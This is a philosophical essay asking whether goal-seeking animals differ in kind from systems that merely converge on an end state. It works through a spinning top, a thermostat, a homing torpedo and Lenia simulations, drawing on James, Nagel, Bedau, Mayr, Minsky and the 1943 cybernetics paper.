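# Does an animal mind differ in kind from a system that only settles into a state? The dog, the spinning top and the machine

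## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A dog buries a bone at the end of the garden. The next day it goes back, sniffs about and digs it up. A spinning top slows, wobbles, falls over and lies still. Both endings are easy to predict, but most people would say that only the dog was looking for something. Philosophers, biologists and psychologists have long argued over what separates a system that pursues something from one that merely ends up somewhere, whether the difference is one of kind or only of degree, and on which side of it machines fall.

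The dog and the top are both physical systems, so being physical cannot be what distinguishes them. The top's behaviour depends on its present spin and tilt, the friction at its tip and the table under it, just as the dog's depends on the present state of its body and brain and the scents that reach its nose. Even René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances, would have put the dog and the top in the same category. As the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran notes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Descartes reserved the mental substance for the rational and conscious part of human beings and explained everything else, including other living things, by mechanics.

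Barandiaran thinks the gap between the energy in a word and the energy of the movement it can cause needs explaining. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule and may set millions of people moving toward another country, while pushing the same bodies there would take at least a billion joules. He grants that the causes are physical in both cases. But this difference in energy isn't enough to show that a system has goals, since a finger on a light switch also releases far more energy than it supplies, and nobody thinks the lamp has goals.

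The dog and the top both have predictable endings, so that does not separate them either. In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a state, or a set of states, toward which a system moves from many starting points. Lying still is an attractor for the top, however hard somebody spins it. If we plotted only the dog's position, starting it from a different corner of the garden each time, it would also converge on one spot.

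In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James instead made the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, his criterion of mind. Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Air bubbles rising through water lodge under an upturned jar. A frog in the same position swims up, meets the glass, searches about, goes down again and escapes under the rim. James wrote that the filings follow a fixed path and reach the end only if accidents allow it, whereas the frog varies its path to reach a fixed end.

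James's own chapter contains a difficult case for his criterion. If a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the physiologist then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes took this as evidence of purpose, and James reported their argument without ruling on it. Either the frog's spinal cord has a mind, or an animal can find a second way to reach an end without one. It seems better to weaken the criterion than to attribute a mind to the spinal cord.

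Ordinary judgement will not settle the matter either. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), the viewers could not help reading intentions into the movements and making up a story about them. The dog seems to everyone to be looking for its bone, but in light of this result, that is only weak evidence that it is.

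### Goals, aboutness and concepts

Asking whether the dog was looking for the bone raises at least three questions: whether the dog has goals, whether any of its inner states are about anything, and whether it has concepts. People often treat these as one question, probably because the answer to all three is yes for an adult human.

Behaviour is goal-directed if it is organised around bringing about an outcome and changes when something blocks the route to that outcome. This definition doesn't specify what must go on inside the animal or machine. It would cover the frog under the jar, and quite possibly the headless frog too.

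Intentionality is the philosophical term for the property of being about or directed at something, including something absent or non-existent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and to the picture of a mind aiming at things as an archer does. The term does not mean intending to act, since beliefs, hopes and fears have intentionality just as intentions do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting a mosquito to go away, a desire directed at the mosquito and at its possible departure.

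Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. He claimed that mental states are directed at things other than themselves, and that their objects have "intentional inexistence", which could mean either that the object exists inside the mind or that it need not exist at all. He also claimed that all mental states, and only mental states, have this directedness, which is why philosophers call intentionality the mark of the mental. In a 1911 appendix he wrote more plainly that whoever thinks of something must exist, but the thing thought of need not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Cleopatra and Caesar must both exist if she kisses him, but a person can love Anna Karenina, who never lived.

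The dog's digging in the garden has the same feature. Suppose a neighbour has already taken the bone. The dog may still dig in the old place, and if it is digging for the bone, it is digging for something that is no longer there. Nothing about the top corresponds to this, since a top cannot strike a table that does not exist.

Words and pictures are a difficulty for Brentano's claim that only mental states are about things. The word "bone" on a shopping list is about bones, even though the list has no mind. The usual reply is that the word gets its aboutness from the people who write and read it. This is derived intentionality, the aboutness a thing has because someone designed, uses or interprets it. Original intentionality is aboutness that a system has in its own right. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes a parallel distinction for action, on which a machine has at most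 derived agency, passed on from its designer, even when its behaviour surprises the designer.

A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can do so wrongly. The possibility of error is the more important part of this definition. Smoke means fire, in a sense, and clouds mean rain, and some philosophers have hoped to use regularities like these to explain how mental states can be about things. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, reports that such theories have had great difficulty accounting for misrepresentation. The difficulty is easy to see when someone mistakes the smoke from a theatre's smoke machine for a sign of fire, because the person has made an error but the smoke has not.

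A concept is an ability to think of things as belonging to a kind. Accounts differ on how much this requires beyond sorting. A dog that carries off bones and leaves sticks is sorting, but this does not by itself show that it thinks of the thing in its mouth as a bone.

A system might have goals without having concepts. On the theory of action that most philosophers treat as standard, an agent acts when its desires and beliefs, which are representations, cause its movements in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents the objection that this is too strict for simpler organisms, some of which seem to act without representing anything. A hungry animal that roams until it finds food, then stops and eats, could be credited with a desire for food. Kim Sterelny has argued that drives can sometimes explain behavior as well as desires do, and a drive need not represent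 food. Elisabeth Pacherie makes the related complaint that philosophers who begin from human intentional action find it hard to give any positive account of more elementary agency.

A dog can illustrate the same gap. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan described a fox terrier called Tony who put his head under the latch of a garden gate, lifted it, waited for the gate to swing open and got out into the road. A single escape like this fits three explanations. Tony may have wanted to reach the road and known how lifting the latch would get him there. He may have had that goal but only associated the latch with getting out, without understanding how latches work. Or he may have lifted the latch because it could be lifted, with no wish to get out.

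Whether any such system is conscious is a further question, which answers about goals, aboutness and concepts do not settle.

### Kind and degree

Two things differ in degree when they have more or less of a shared property, as when one dog is heavier than another. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks altogether. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". He thought the interval between the lowest fishes and the apes was wider than the one between apes and humans, but filled by "numberless gradations". Darwin was comparing animals only with other animals, so his scale does not cover a spinning top. More generally, gradations between two things do not rule out a difference in kind, because a series of small steps can end in one.

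Oil in a pan over a low flame is an everyday case. At first, heat passes up through the oil by conduction, and the oil as a whole stays where it is. As someone gradually turns up the flame, the only change for a while is that more heat passes through. Then small fluctuations grow instead of dying away, and the oil begins to circulate in a regular pattern of cells, rising in some places and sinking in others. The cells hold their shape as long as the heat continues, and they carry it upward faster than conduction did. The temperature rose gradually throughout, but the cooler oil did not circulate at all.

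Barandiaran uses such convection cells as a model of how order can arise without anyone imposing it. They show that gradual change is compatible with a difference in kind, but they do not show that goals or thoughts arose in this way. A difference in kind also does not need a sharp boundary. Barandiaran thinks that living organisation differs from the order of crystals and whirlpools, but he allows cases in between, such as large thunderstorms, whose distinct parts help to keep the whole going for a while before it decays.

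Whether a dog and a top differ in kind also depends on which property is being compared. They differ in kind with respect to fur, for example. Saying that they differ in kind is informative only if one names the property and explains what it has to do with looking for a bone.

### Four questions to put to each case

The candidates for that property can be reduced to four questions, which apply equally to a spinning top, a dog and a computer program.

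1. Flexible means: if something blocks the usual route, does the system find another?
2. Error about the absent: can the system pursue something that is not there, and be wrong by a standard of its own?
3. Ownership of the goal: is the goal the system's own, or someone else's?
4. Recombination in thought: can the system combine what it sorts with other things it knows, in new thoughts?

"Flexible means" refers to James's test without his claim that it reveals a mind. It comes in degrees, since a system may have anywhere from one detour available to hundreds.

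A comparison that James took from the German writer Liebmann helps explain the phrase "a standard of its own". A clock that runs slow is wrong by the standard of the people who read it. It follows the same mechanical laws as the best chronometer, and nothing in it registers the slowness as a fault. A man who says "twice four are two" also follows physical laws, but he notices the slip at once. The man is conscious of his error, but the question does not require consciousness, only that the standard belong to the system and not just to an onlooker.

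The hardest of the four to define is what makes a standard or a goal belong to a system. Barandiaran requires an agent to be an identifiable individual, to be the source of what it does, and to act according to some goal or norm. An epileptic seizure comes from within a person but is not something the person does. Machines, he adds, need other agents for their design and continued existence. Berkich reports a similar sceptical argument that the actions of a Mars rover merely extend the agency of the engineers who built it. But where a thing came from may be a separate question from whose goals it has. Lynne Rudder Baker, who argued in 1981 that computers cannot act, later denied that being made for a purpose makes artefacts in any way deficient as objects.

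Baker also gives an example that helps explain recombination. She renders the reasoning of a dog that goes back to its bone as "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there." A want combines with information about a place, and an action follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson put great weight on this step because it treats what the animal wants and believes as premises. However, Baker offers her English wording as an approximation. The question is whether the dog's own states have separate parts for "bone", "buried" and "over there", so that "over there" could also be used in a thought about a ball or a rival dog.

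### Where the line might fall

According to one position, the difference in kind is life, because only a system that keeps itself going by its own activity has goals, while other systems have equilibria. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, note that agency is commonly treated as a property of living things, but they tie it instead to hierarchical structure and control. According to a second position, the difference is representation, so a system is looking for a bone only if it has an inner state that stands for the bone and could be mistaken. According to a third, the difference is language and reasons. Davidson, for example, denied that creatures without language have beliefs and desires.

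These three positions may answer different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. Someone could hold that goals begin with life, aboutness with representation, and concepts with language, and disagree only with those who want a single dividing line. All three positions do conflict with the view that there is no difference in kind anywhere between the top and the human being. That view gets much of its appeal from Daniel Dennett's proposal that it is appropriate to ascribe mental states wherever doing so yields successful predictions.

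## A spinning top coming to rest

A top stood on its tip without spinning falls over at once, because the slightest lean puts its centre of mass to one side of the tip and gravity then increases the lean. Gravity pulls on a spinning top in the same way, but its axis moves sideways instead of straight down. The axis swings slowly round the vertical, a motion physicists call precession, often with a quicker nodding called nutation.

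A top that spins upright so steadily that it hardly seems to move is a "sleeping" top. *Lagrangian Dynamics*, a set of lecture notes from 2004/05, works out when it stays that way. Suppose the axis leans by a small angle θ. Gravity tends to increase the lean, in proportion to Mgl, where M is the top's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and l the distance from the tip to the centre of mass. The spin tends to reduce the lean, in proportion to I₃²ω²/4I₁. Here ω is the rate of spin, and I₃ and I₁ are moments of inertia, which measure how hard it is to change a body's rotation. I₃ applies to rotation about the top's own axis, and I₁ to tipping about the point. Together they give

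I₁ × (acceleration of θ) = (Mgl − I₃²ω²/4I₁) × θ

If the bracket is negative, the top accelerates back toward the vertical whenever it leans, so it sways a little and stays up. If the bracket is positive, any lean grows exponentially. The change comes where the bracket equals zero, at a spin of

ω = 2√(Mgl·I₁)/I₃

Suppose, as an invented example, that a top is a thin disc with a mass of 0.1 kg and a radius of 3 cm, on a stem of negligible weight that holds the centre of mass 3 cm above the tip. Then I₃ is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ kg m², I₁ is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ kg m² and Mgl is about 0.029 newton metres. The threshold is about 81 radians per second, or 13 turns a second. A child starts this top at 200 radians per second, and friction slows it with a time constant of 20 seconds, which means the spin drops to about 37% of its value every 20 seconds. The top reaches the threshold after 20 × ln(200/81), or about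 18 seconds.

Nothing dramatic happens at that instant, but a second and a half later the spin is down to about 75 radians per second, and a lean too small to see is doubling roughly every tenth of a second. The top "wakes up", in the words of *Lagrangian Dynamics*, and staggers until its rim hits the table. It then rolls and scrapes to a stop as friction uses up the rest of its energy.

Friction also helps keep the top upright. The calculation above leaves friction out, so a nudge to a sleeping top would set it swaying for ever. *The geometric phase and the dry friction of sleeping tops* (2021) describes a computer simulation of a top with friction on a sloping surface. At first the simulated top nods and picks up speed. Then the nodding dies away, and the top precesses for a while before ending up asleep, moving across and down the slope at a constant speed.

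### What the top shares with a goal-seeker

The child can start the top at 150 or 300 radians per second, clockwise or anticlockwise, upright or slightly tilted, and it will always end up lying on its side. If the child flicks it lightly after five seconds, it wobbles and then steadies. The simulated top on the slope also converges, to a path that depends on the friction, the steepness of the slope and the direction of spin, but not on the top's shape or how fast it spins.

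Many philosophers have used features like these to define goal-directed systems. In Ernest Nagel's version, behaviour is plastic if it can reach a state from different starting points or by different paths, and persistent if it adjusts, within limits, to anything that would prevent that state. Mark Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays near 90%. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water and its muscles change how fast they release it, until the level returns to normal.

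However, a marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back after a push. A pendulum swinging to rest does the same. One could accept the marble, the pendulum and the top as goal-directed, but Nagel saw that the term would then apply to nearly every process and so distinguish nothing. Hans Jonas used the example of a clock running down to make a related objection to a 1943 definition of purpose.

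Unlike the marble, the top has two states that look like goals. For the first 18 seconds it recovers its upright position after small disturbances. After that, every disturbance helps to bring it down, and once it lies still it can't easily leave that state. We could say that the top was trying to stay up and failed, or that it was trying to lie down and was delayed. The equations describe both stages completely but give no reason to prefer either account. Bedau notes a similar problem with goal-directed systems that break and settle into the wrong state. Plasticity and persistence would imply that the wrong state is now the system's goal. By that reasoning, a dog that collapses from heat on the way to its bone would have been heading for the spot where it collapsed.

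A system can therefore converge on an end state and recover from small pushes without having a goal. Those who think goals are a matter of how a system behaves have usually replied by adding a condition. Excluding the top is easy, but it is harder to find a condition that excludes it for a good reason, without also excluding the kidneys or letting in something just as inert.

### Romeo, the filings and the rolling ball

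In his chapter, James compares Romeo to the iron filings, which press against a card instead of going round it to reach the magnet. Romeo is drawn to Juliet as the filings are drawn to the magnet, and with nothing in the way he moves toward her in just as straight a line. But if somebody builds a wall between them, Romeo climbs over it, reaching the same end by another path, as the frog under the jar does.

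The top fails this test. If the child stands a heavy book next to it, the top may topple against the book and stay there, propped at an angle. It doesn't move around the book to a clear patch of table where it could lie flat. The top can reach the table by many paths, but these all come from different starting conditions, and none is a response to a blocked route.

A ball rolling down a rough slope is harder to dismiss. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, used this example in *Intentions*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. The ball seems to try to get round obstacles, and someone who knew nothing about gravity might think its goal was to reach the bottom. It does get round some obstacles, though a hollow will trap it. So if the test is only whether a system ever gets past an obstacle, both the ball and Romeo pass, and the only difference is that Romeo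 is better at it.

James treated Romeo differently because he thought that in an intelligent agent, the idea of the end, before the end exists, helps determine what the agent does. This criterion would exclude both the ball and the top on principle, since neither has an idea of anything. But simpler animals may not meet it either. Besides the headless frog, James reports Friedrich Goltz's finding that frogs without their cerebral hemispheres would often still swim down and out from under an upturned glass. It is far from clear that such a frog has an idea of the air above.

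### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel looked for the difference in how the forces on a system are related. In a simple pendulum, the distance of the bob from its lowest point fixes the force that brings it back, so the pendulum has no separate control. Nagel therefore required that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others.

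Bedau points out that the condition depends on which variables Nagel meant. If he meant any variables that govern the system, the condition is too easy to meet. Bedau gives the example of a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature. Temperature and gravity vary independently, so this pendulum meets the condition, yet it is no more goal-directed than one on a string. The top also meets it, because at any moment it could have almost any combination of spin and lean.

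Perhaps the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring ones. This condition excludes the top, because at a given spin the lean alone determines both how strongly gravity tips the top and how strongly the spin resists. Unfortunately, it also excludes the kidneys, because a healthy animal's response to too much water depends on how much excess water there is.

Nagel revised the condition to allow for this. The disturbing and restoring forces must be independent *apart from* any balance the system's own structure brings about. He had in mind the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing its steam supply. If an engineer unhooks the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, because no law of nature connects the two. Bedau replies that if the marble's bowl is smashed, the marble no longer returns to the middle, so its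 return also depended on a structure and not on laws of nature alone.

The top's recovery depends on how it is built, as the engine's does, so the top meets the revised condition. If the invented top had the same mass and height but a disc only 1 cm in radius, its threshold would rise from 81 to about 660 radians per second, and it would fall over at once if started at 200.

Bedau tests whether the top lacks goals only because it is too simple. He hangs a pendulum with a steel bob from a balloon by a rubber band, above an electromagnet. He puts the apparatus in a chamber without gravity, powers the magnet from a distant waterfall and makes the temperature depend on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. The chain of causes is now long and roundabout, but the pendulum is still not trying to do anything. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for any view that goals appear once the machinery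 is complicated enough.

### Programmes and descriptions

Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, asked instead what makes a process reach its end. A dropped stone hits the ground because of gravity, and Mayr called such processes "teleomatic". He reserved "teleonomic" for systems that run on a programme of coded information. One of his examples was the wood thrush, which flies south in autumn. He thought it a mistake to say only that the thrush migrates "and thereby escapes" the winter, because this leaves out why it migrates. Saying that it migrates "in order to escape" conveys that a programme governs the flight.

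Mayr (1992) described an older quarrel in which one side explained everything by movements and forces and rejected all talk of purposes, while deists, natural theologians and vitalists accepted such talk. The idea of a programme was attractive because it gave something to both sides. The programme is physically present in the thrush before its journey starts, so nobody needs to suppose that the coming winter acts backwards in time to make the bird fly south.

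This condition requires something that the thrush has and the top lacks, so it excludes the top. But it is still unclear when a structure counts as coded information. The width of the disc determines how long the top will stand, so why isn't the disc a programme for standing? Most people would answer that the disc causes the top to stand without encoding anything about standing, but that answer needs a theory of information to support it. A programme also seems insufficient by itself. The pins on a music box's cylinder encode a whole tune, but if a pin breaks, the box plays on with a gap, and nothing in it corrects for the missing note.

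Minsky combined the two ideas in *Intentions*, where a goal requires both persistence and an image or description of the wanted state. His example is Builder, a program that stacks blocks into a tower and starts again whenever somebody knocks the tower down. Despite its persistence, Builder wants a tower only if it contains something like a description of one. Minsky called a system that meets both requirements a difference-engine. By this standard, the music box has no goal because it doesn't persist, and neither the rolling ball nor the top has one because they contain no description.

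But Minsky then weakened his own condition. He credited the physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert with showing that one can predict a rolling ball perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its energy, and he decided it was futile to ask whether such systems "really" want anything. If successful prediction were enough, the top would qualify along with the ball. However, Minsky had required the system to *contain* the description, and here the description of low energy is in the physicist's notebook, not in the ball. He could have kept the condition and said that the ball fails it.

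### Far from equilibrium

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, wants to explain goals without appealing to conscious intention, vital forces or causes that act backward in time. He accepts that a goal is an attractor, but counts only *far-from-equilibrium* attractors as goals. A system far from equilibrium, such as a candle flame or a living body, keeps its form only while energy flows through it, whereas a system at equilibrium, such as a stone on the ground, stays as it is without any further supply of energy.

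If goals are far-from-equilibrium attractors, lying still cannot be a top's goal, because a top lying on its side is at equilibrium. Spinning upright is not a goal of an ordinary child's top either, because the top only runs down the energy it started with. A whip-top, however, is a toy that a child keeps spinning by lashing it with a cord. As long as the child keeps lashing it regularly, it spins fast enough to stay upright, uses energy continuously and recovers from small pushes. On this account, staying upright looks like a goal of the whip-top, and the whip has given a goal to a thing that had none. That seems no more plausible than Bedau's magnet doing so. Oil circulating in a heated pan would also have a goal for the same reason.

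*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) raises the opposite worry, that the restriction keeps too much out. The researchers studied Lenia, a computer simulation on a grid. Each cell holds a value between 0 and 1, which changes according to a weighted average of the cells around it. Some starting arrangements settle into compact patterns that keep their shape as they glide across the grid, which enthusiasts call creatures. Cool and colleagues put four creatures into ten environments containing blind regions, from which no information could reach the surrounding cells. They started each creature at the centre, facing each of 360 directions in turn, and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps each time.

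Contact with a blind region could destroy a creature. Three of the four tended to turn away from such regions, although nobody had designed or evolved them to do so. The fourth usually died. To find out why, Cool and colleagues blocked small patches at every point of each creature's body. A patch on the right flank generally turned the creature left, and one on the left flank turned it right. The creatures made large turns only when their shape became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. As a creature recovered, it regained its old shape but not its old heading, so it moved off in a new direction.

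According to Cool and colleagues, Heylighen restricts goal-directedness to systems far from equilibrium because people wouldn't intuitively see a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl as goal-directed. They object that this excludes systems that meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness. Lenia, for example, has no explicit quantity corresponding to energy, so it is hard to say what being far from equilibrium would mean there. Cool and colleagues would rather put all systems, including the ball, on one scale and rank them by the structure of their attractors.

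They are right that an intuition about balls is a weak basis for a rule about energy. It is less clear that the creatures should count as goal-directed. A nudged top also recovers its upright spin in a different place from where it started, and a top that brushes against a book may move away and keep spinning. Cool and colleagues themselves attribute the avoidance to the dynamics that maintain the creature's shape, not to any representation of danger. The creatures steer much better than a top does, but judging by these experiments, the difference is one of degree. A scale of goal-directedness would at least avoid Nagel's worry that the word "goal-directed" distinguishes nothing, and other researchers have proposed numerical measures. But placing the ball in the bowl at the bottom of that scale means giving up the attempt to say what the ball lacks.

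### Good for whom?

Bedau thinks that all these conditions fail because they concern only how a system moves. He suggests that a pendulum's return to rest isn't goal-directed because it benefits nothing, whereas a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker. To show that value makes the difference, he imagines an animal that keeps its balance using a marble in a bowl inside its head. The marble rolls just as it would in any other bowl, but it is now part of a goal-directed system because its rolling benefits the animal.

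A top's spinning has value because it amuses the child who spins it. But on Bedau's view this makes the top part of a larger system, the child at play, and the goal is the child's. For something to be good for the top, the top would need interests of its own. Bedau compares a plant with the whirlpool in a draining bath. Both need water to keep going, but water is good only for the plant, because only the plant can be better or worse off. This excludes both the ordinary top and the whip-top because they lack interests, which are relevant to having goals.

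The reason is incomplete, though. Bedau grants that we would need a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and whirlpools do not. Without one, someone who doubted that the plant had goals would probably doubt that it had interests too.

### Does the observer decide?

All the conditions so far assume that there is a fact about which systems have goals. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that whether a system has goals depends on where an observer draws its boundary. A goal-directed process takes many possible starting states to a few final ones. This is a fall in entropy, which here measures how many different states the system might be in. Nobody can work out from the final state how the process began. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about the beginning can't have disappeared and must have moved outside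 the boundary.

She illustrates this with James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary demon, who operates a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. Wherever the molecules start, they all end up on the left. An observer who considers only the gas could say that it wants to shrink. But if the observer includes the demon's memory, which records where each molecule came from, the total entropy has stayed the same and no convergence is left to explain.

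The top fits this argument well. Considered alone, it comes to rest whatever its starting speed. But the invented top carries about 0.9 joules of spin energy at 200 radians per second and only about 0.2 at 100, and nearly all of it ends up as heat in the table and the air. If the system includes the table and the air, different starting speeds lead to different final states. Samengo reasons in the same way about a dog that buries a bone. Nobody can keep track of everything in the dog's brain, so it is more efficient to say that the dog wants to bury the bone. She concludes that purposeful agents are mental constructs of observers and do not exist in themselves.

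Samengo is right that convergence depends on what one counts as the system. Speed similarly depends on a frame of reference, but that doesn't mean cars have no speed until somebody looks at them. Once an observer has chosen a boundary, the observer doesn't decide whether the states inside it converge. Samengo partly accepts this. She writes that "merits are shared" between observers and the world, and adds that people who see purposes everywhere make poor predictions. For example, the theory that the gas wants to shrink would fail whenever the demon stopped acting on it.

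Samengo holds that observing goal-directed behaviour is itself goal-directed, which raises a harder problem. If a goal exists only where an observer has marked out an agent, then the observer's goal needs an observer too, and so on without end. She suggests that a brain can mark out its own self, but admits she has no finished account of this. Bedau objects to the related view that goals depend on human interest. Undiscovered forms of life presumably have goals though nobody has taken an interest in them, and caring whether a marble gets back to the bottom of its bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

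Some systems may also determine their own boundaries. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground norms in the self-maintenance of autonomous systems, which would make an organism's goals depend on what keeps it going rather than on how anyone describes it. A top has a clear edge but does nothing to maintain it. If its rim chips, no process in the top repairs the damage.

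Samengo's argument still gives us a reason to distrust convergence as a sign of goals. Physical processes constantly pass information to their surroundings, so it is easy to draw a boundary around something that converges, and the top is one of the easiest cases.

### The top and the four questions

The top lacks flexible means of the kind Romeo has. It can absorb a small push, but when something blocks its fall, it has no other way to reach the table. It also makes no errors about what is absent. If it slides off the edge of the table, it drops to the floor, but it was not mistaken about where the table ended. A child who hoped for a longer spin may say that the top fell too soon, but that judgment uses the child's standard, as with the slow clock.

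The top also has no goal of its own. A child may want it to stay up and a parent may want it to fall, but nothing about the top makes either outcome its goal. It doesn't sort things into kinds, so it has nothing to recombine in thought.

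## A thermostat and a homing torpedo

Once a top begins to fall, nothing in it corrects the fall. Many machines do correct themselves, and in the 1940s a few scientists concluded that some of these machines have purposes. A household thermostat is the simplest one to examine.

The following room is an invention, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. It is 5 °C outside. The room loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the outside air, and a heater can add 4 °C an hour. If T is the room's temperature in °C and time is in hours, then

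dT/dt = −k(T − 5) + 4u

Here u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, and k measures how leaky the room is. With the windows shut, k is 0.1.

Without the heater, the room settles as a top does. A warm room cools toward 5 °C and a freezing one warms toward it, so 5 °C is an attractor, but nobody would say that the room is trying to reach it.

A thermostat added to the room turns the heater on when the temperature falls below 19 °C and off when it rises above 21 °C. If the heater stayed on permanently, the room would reach 45 °C. With the heater on, the room warms from 19 °C to 21 °C in 10 × ln(26/24) hours, or 48 minutes. With it off, the room cools back to 19 °C in 10 × ln(16/14) hours, or 80 minutes. So the heater runs for about 48 minutes in every 128.

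Then someone opens a window and k doubles to 0.2. The room now takes 122 minutes to warm up and 40 to cool down. The heater runs about three quarters of the time, and the temperature still stays between 19 °C and 21 °C. A timer that ran the heater for 48 minutes in every 128, whatever the temperature, would do as well as the thermostat while the window was shut, keeping the room at about 20 °C on average. With the window open, the average would drop to 12.5 °C.

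The thermostat works because the heater affects the temperature and the temperature affects the heater. This is negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and a reference state drives a change that reduces the gap. It works only within limits. If someone opens more windows and k rises to 0.4, the heater stays on permanently but the room stays at 15 °C. It also depends on the wiring. If an electrician swaps two contacts, the heater comes on above 21 °C and goes off below 19 °C. With the windows shut, a room at 22 °C will heat up to 45 °C, and a room at 18 °C will cool to 5 °C.

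### The classification of 1943

The idea that such machines have purposes came out of war work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to work out where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and an intended one. Engineers had used negative feedback since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth now applied it to animals and people too. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, behaviourist psychologists at the time treated "purpose" and "goal-directedness" as dirty words.

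In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classify a thing's behaviour by its inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. They first divide behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown object's behaviour is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because the energy that carries the bird stays in the air around it.

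They then divide active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

Only some purposeful behaviour uses feedback while it is under way. A frog strikes at a fly so fast that no signal from its eye could correct the movement once it has started. Rosenblueth and colleagues think that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time. The frog gets them before it strikes, while a machine that follows a moving light gets them throughout.

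Behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs toward where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. A bloodhound following a trail makes no prediction, because smell gives it information only about places. Rosenblueth and colleagues guess that the nervous system of a rat or a dog cannot manage third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this may account for part of the gap between humans and other mammals. On this view, the gap is largely one of degree. They also report that no qualitative difference between machines and organisms has appeared "so far".

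Rosenblueth and colleagues' best evidence that one analysis fits both machines and bodies comes from medicine. If a machine chasing a light overshoots badly, it gets a stronger signal to turn back and overshoots by more, so its swings widen until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum have a very similar problem when a doctor asks them to lift a glass of water to their lips. The hand swings further to each side as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison is good evidence that feedback helps people carry out their purposes, but much weaker evidence that whatever has feedback has a purpose, since the patient still wants a drink however badly the feedback works.

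### Why the torpedo and not the clock

Rosenblueth and colleagues think only some machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed specifically to have no purpose. A gun may serve a purpose, but a person can also fire it at random, so hitting a target isn't part of how it works. A clock has a purpose for its maker and moves in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed toward a specific final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues do consider a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically" purposeful.

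A torpedo that steers by the noise of a ship's engines turns when the ship turns, but an ordinary clock does not adjust when its circumstances change. If a traveller carries the clock from London to Paris, it goes on showing London time. It was right in London because someone had set it, and it cannot detect that it is now an hour slow.

The torpedo's purpose also does not require a future explosion to act on the past, because its rudder moves in response to noise arriving now. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that scientists had discarded the concept of purpose mainly because philosophers had defined it as a cause that comes after its effect. They therefore redefined "teleological" behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback, which is compatible with determinism. Mayr's programme for the migrating thrush also explains purpose without a later cause, and it does not require feedback.

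The thermostat, which they do not discuss, fits their scheme rather badly. The heated room never reaches a final condition, because it keeps warming and cooling for as long as the fuel lasts. The thermostat is also passive, like the soaring bird, unless we count the heater as part of it. Since they divide only active behaviour into purposeful and random, a vulture's glide toward a carcass would not count as purposeful unless it flapped its wings. They can hardly have intended that. It would be simpler to drop the condition about energy and define purpose by negative feedback alone.

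### Whose goal does the torpedo miss?

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote a critique of cybernetics in the early 1950s, objected to defining a goal as a final condition. Under that definition, the goal of a clock would be to run down, and the goal of every animal would be to die.

The feedback condition rules out stopping as a clock's goal and death as an animal's. A clock's spring does not adjust to make the clock stop sooner, and an animal that has just escaped from a fox does not act to bring its death closer. But being a final condition then has nothing to do with being a goal, so we need another way to identify the reference state. We can read a thermostat's reference state from its dial, but an animal has no dial to read.

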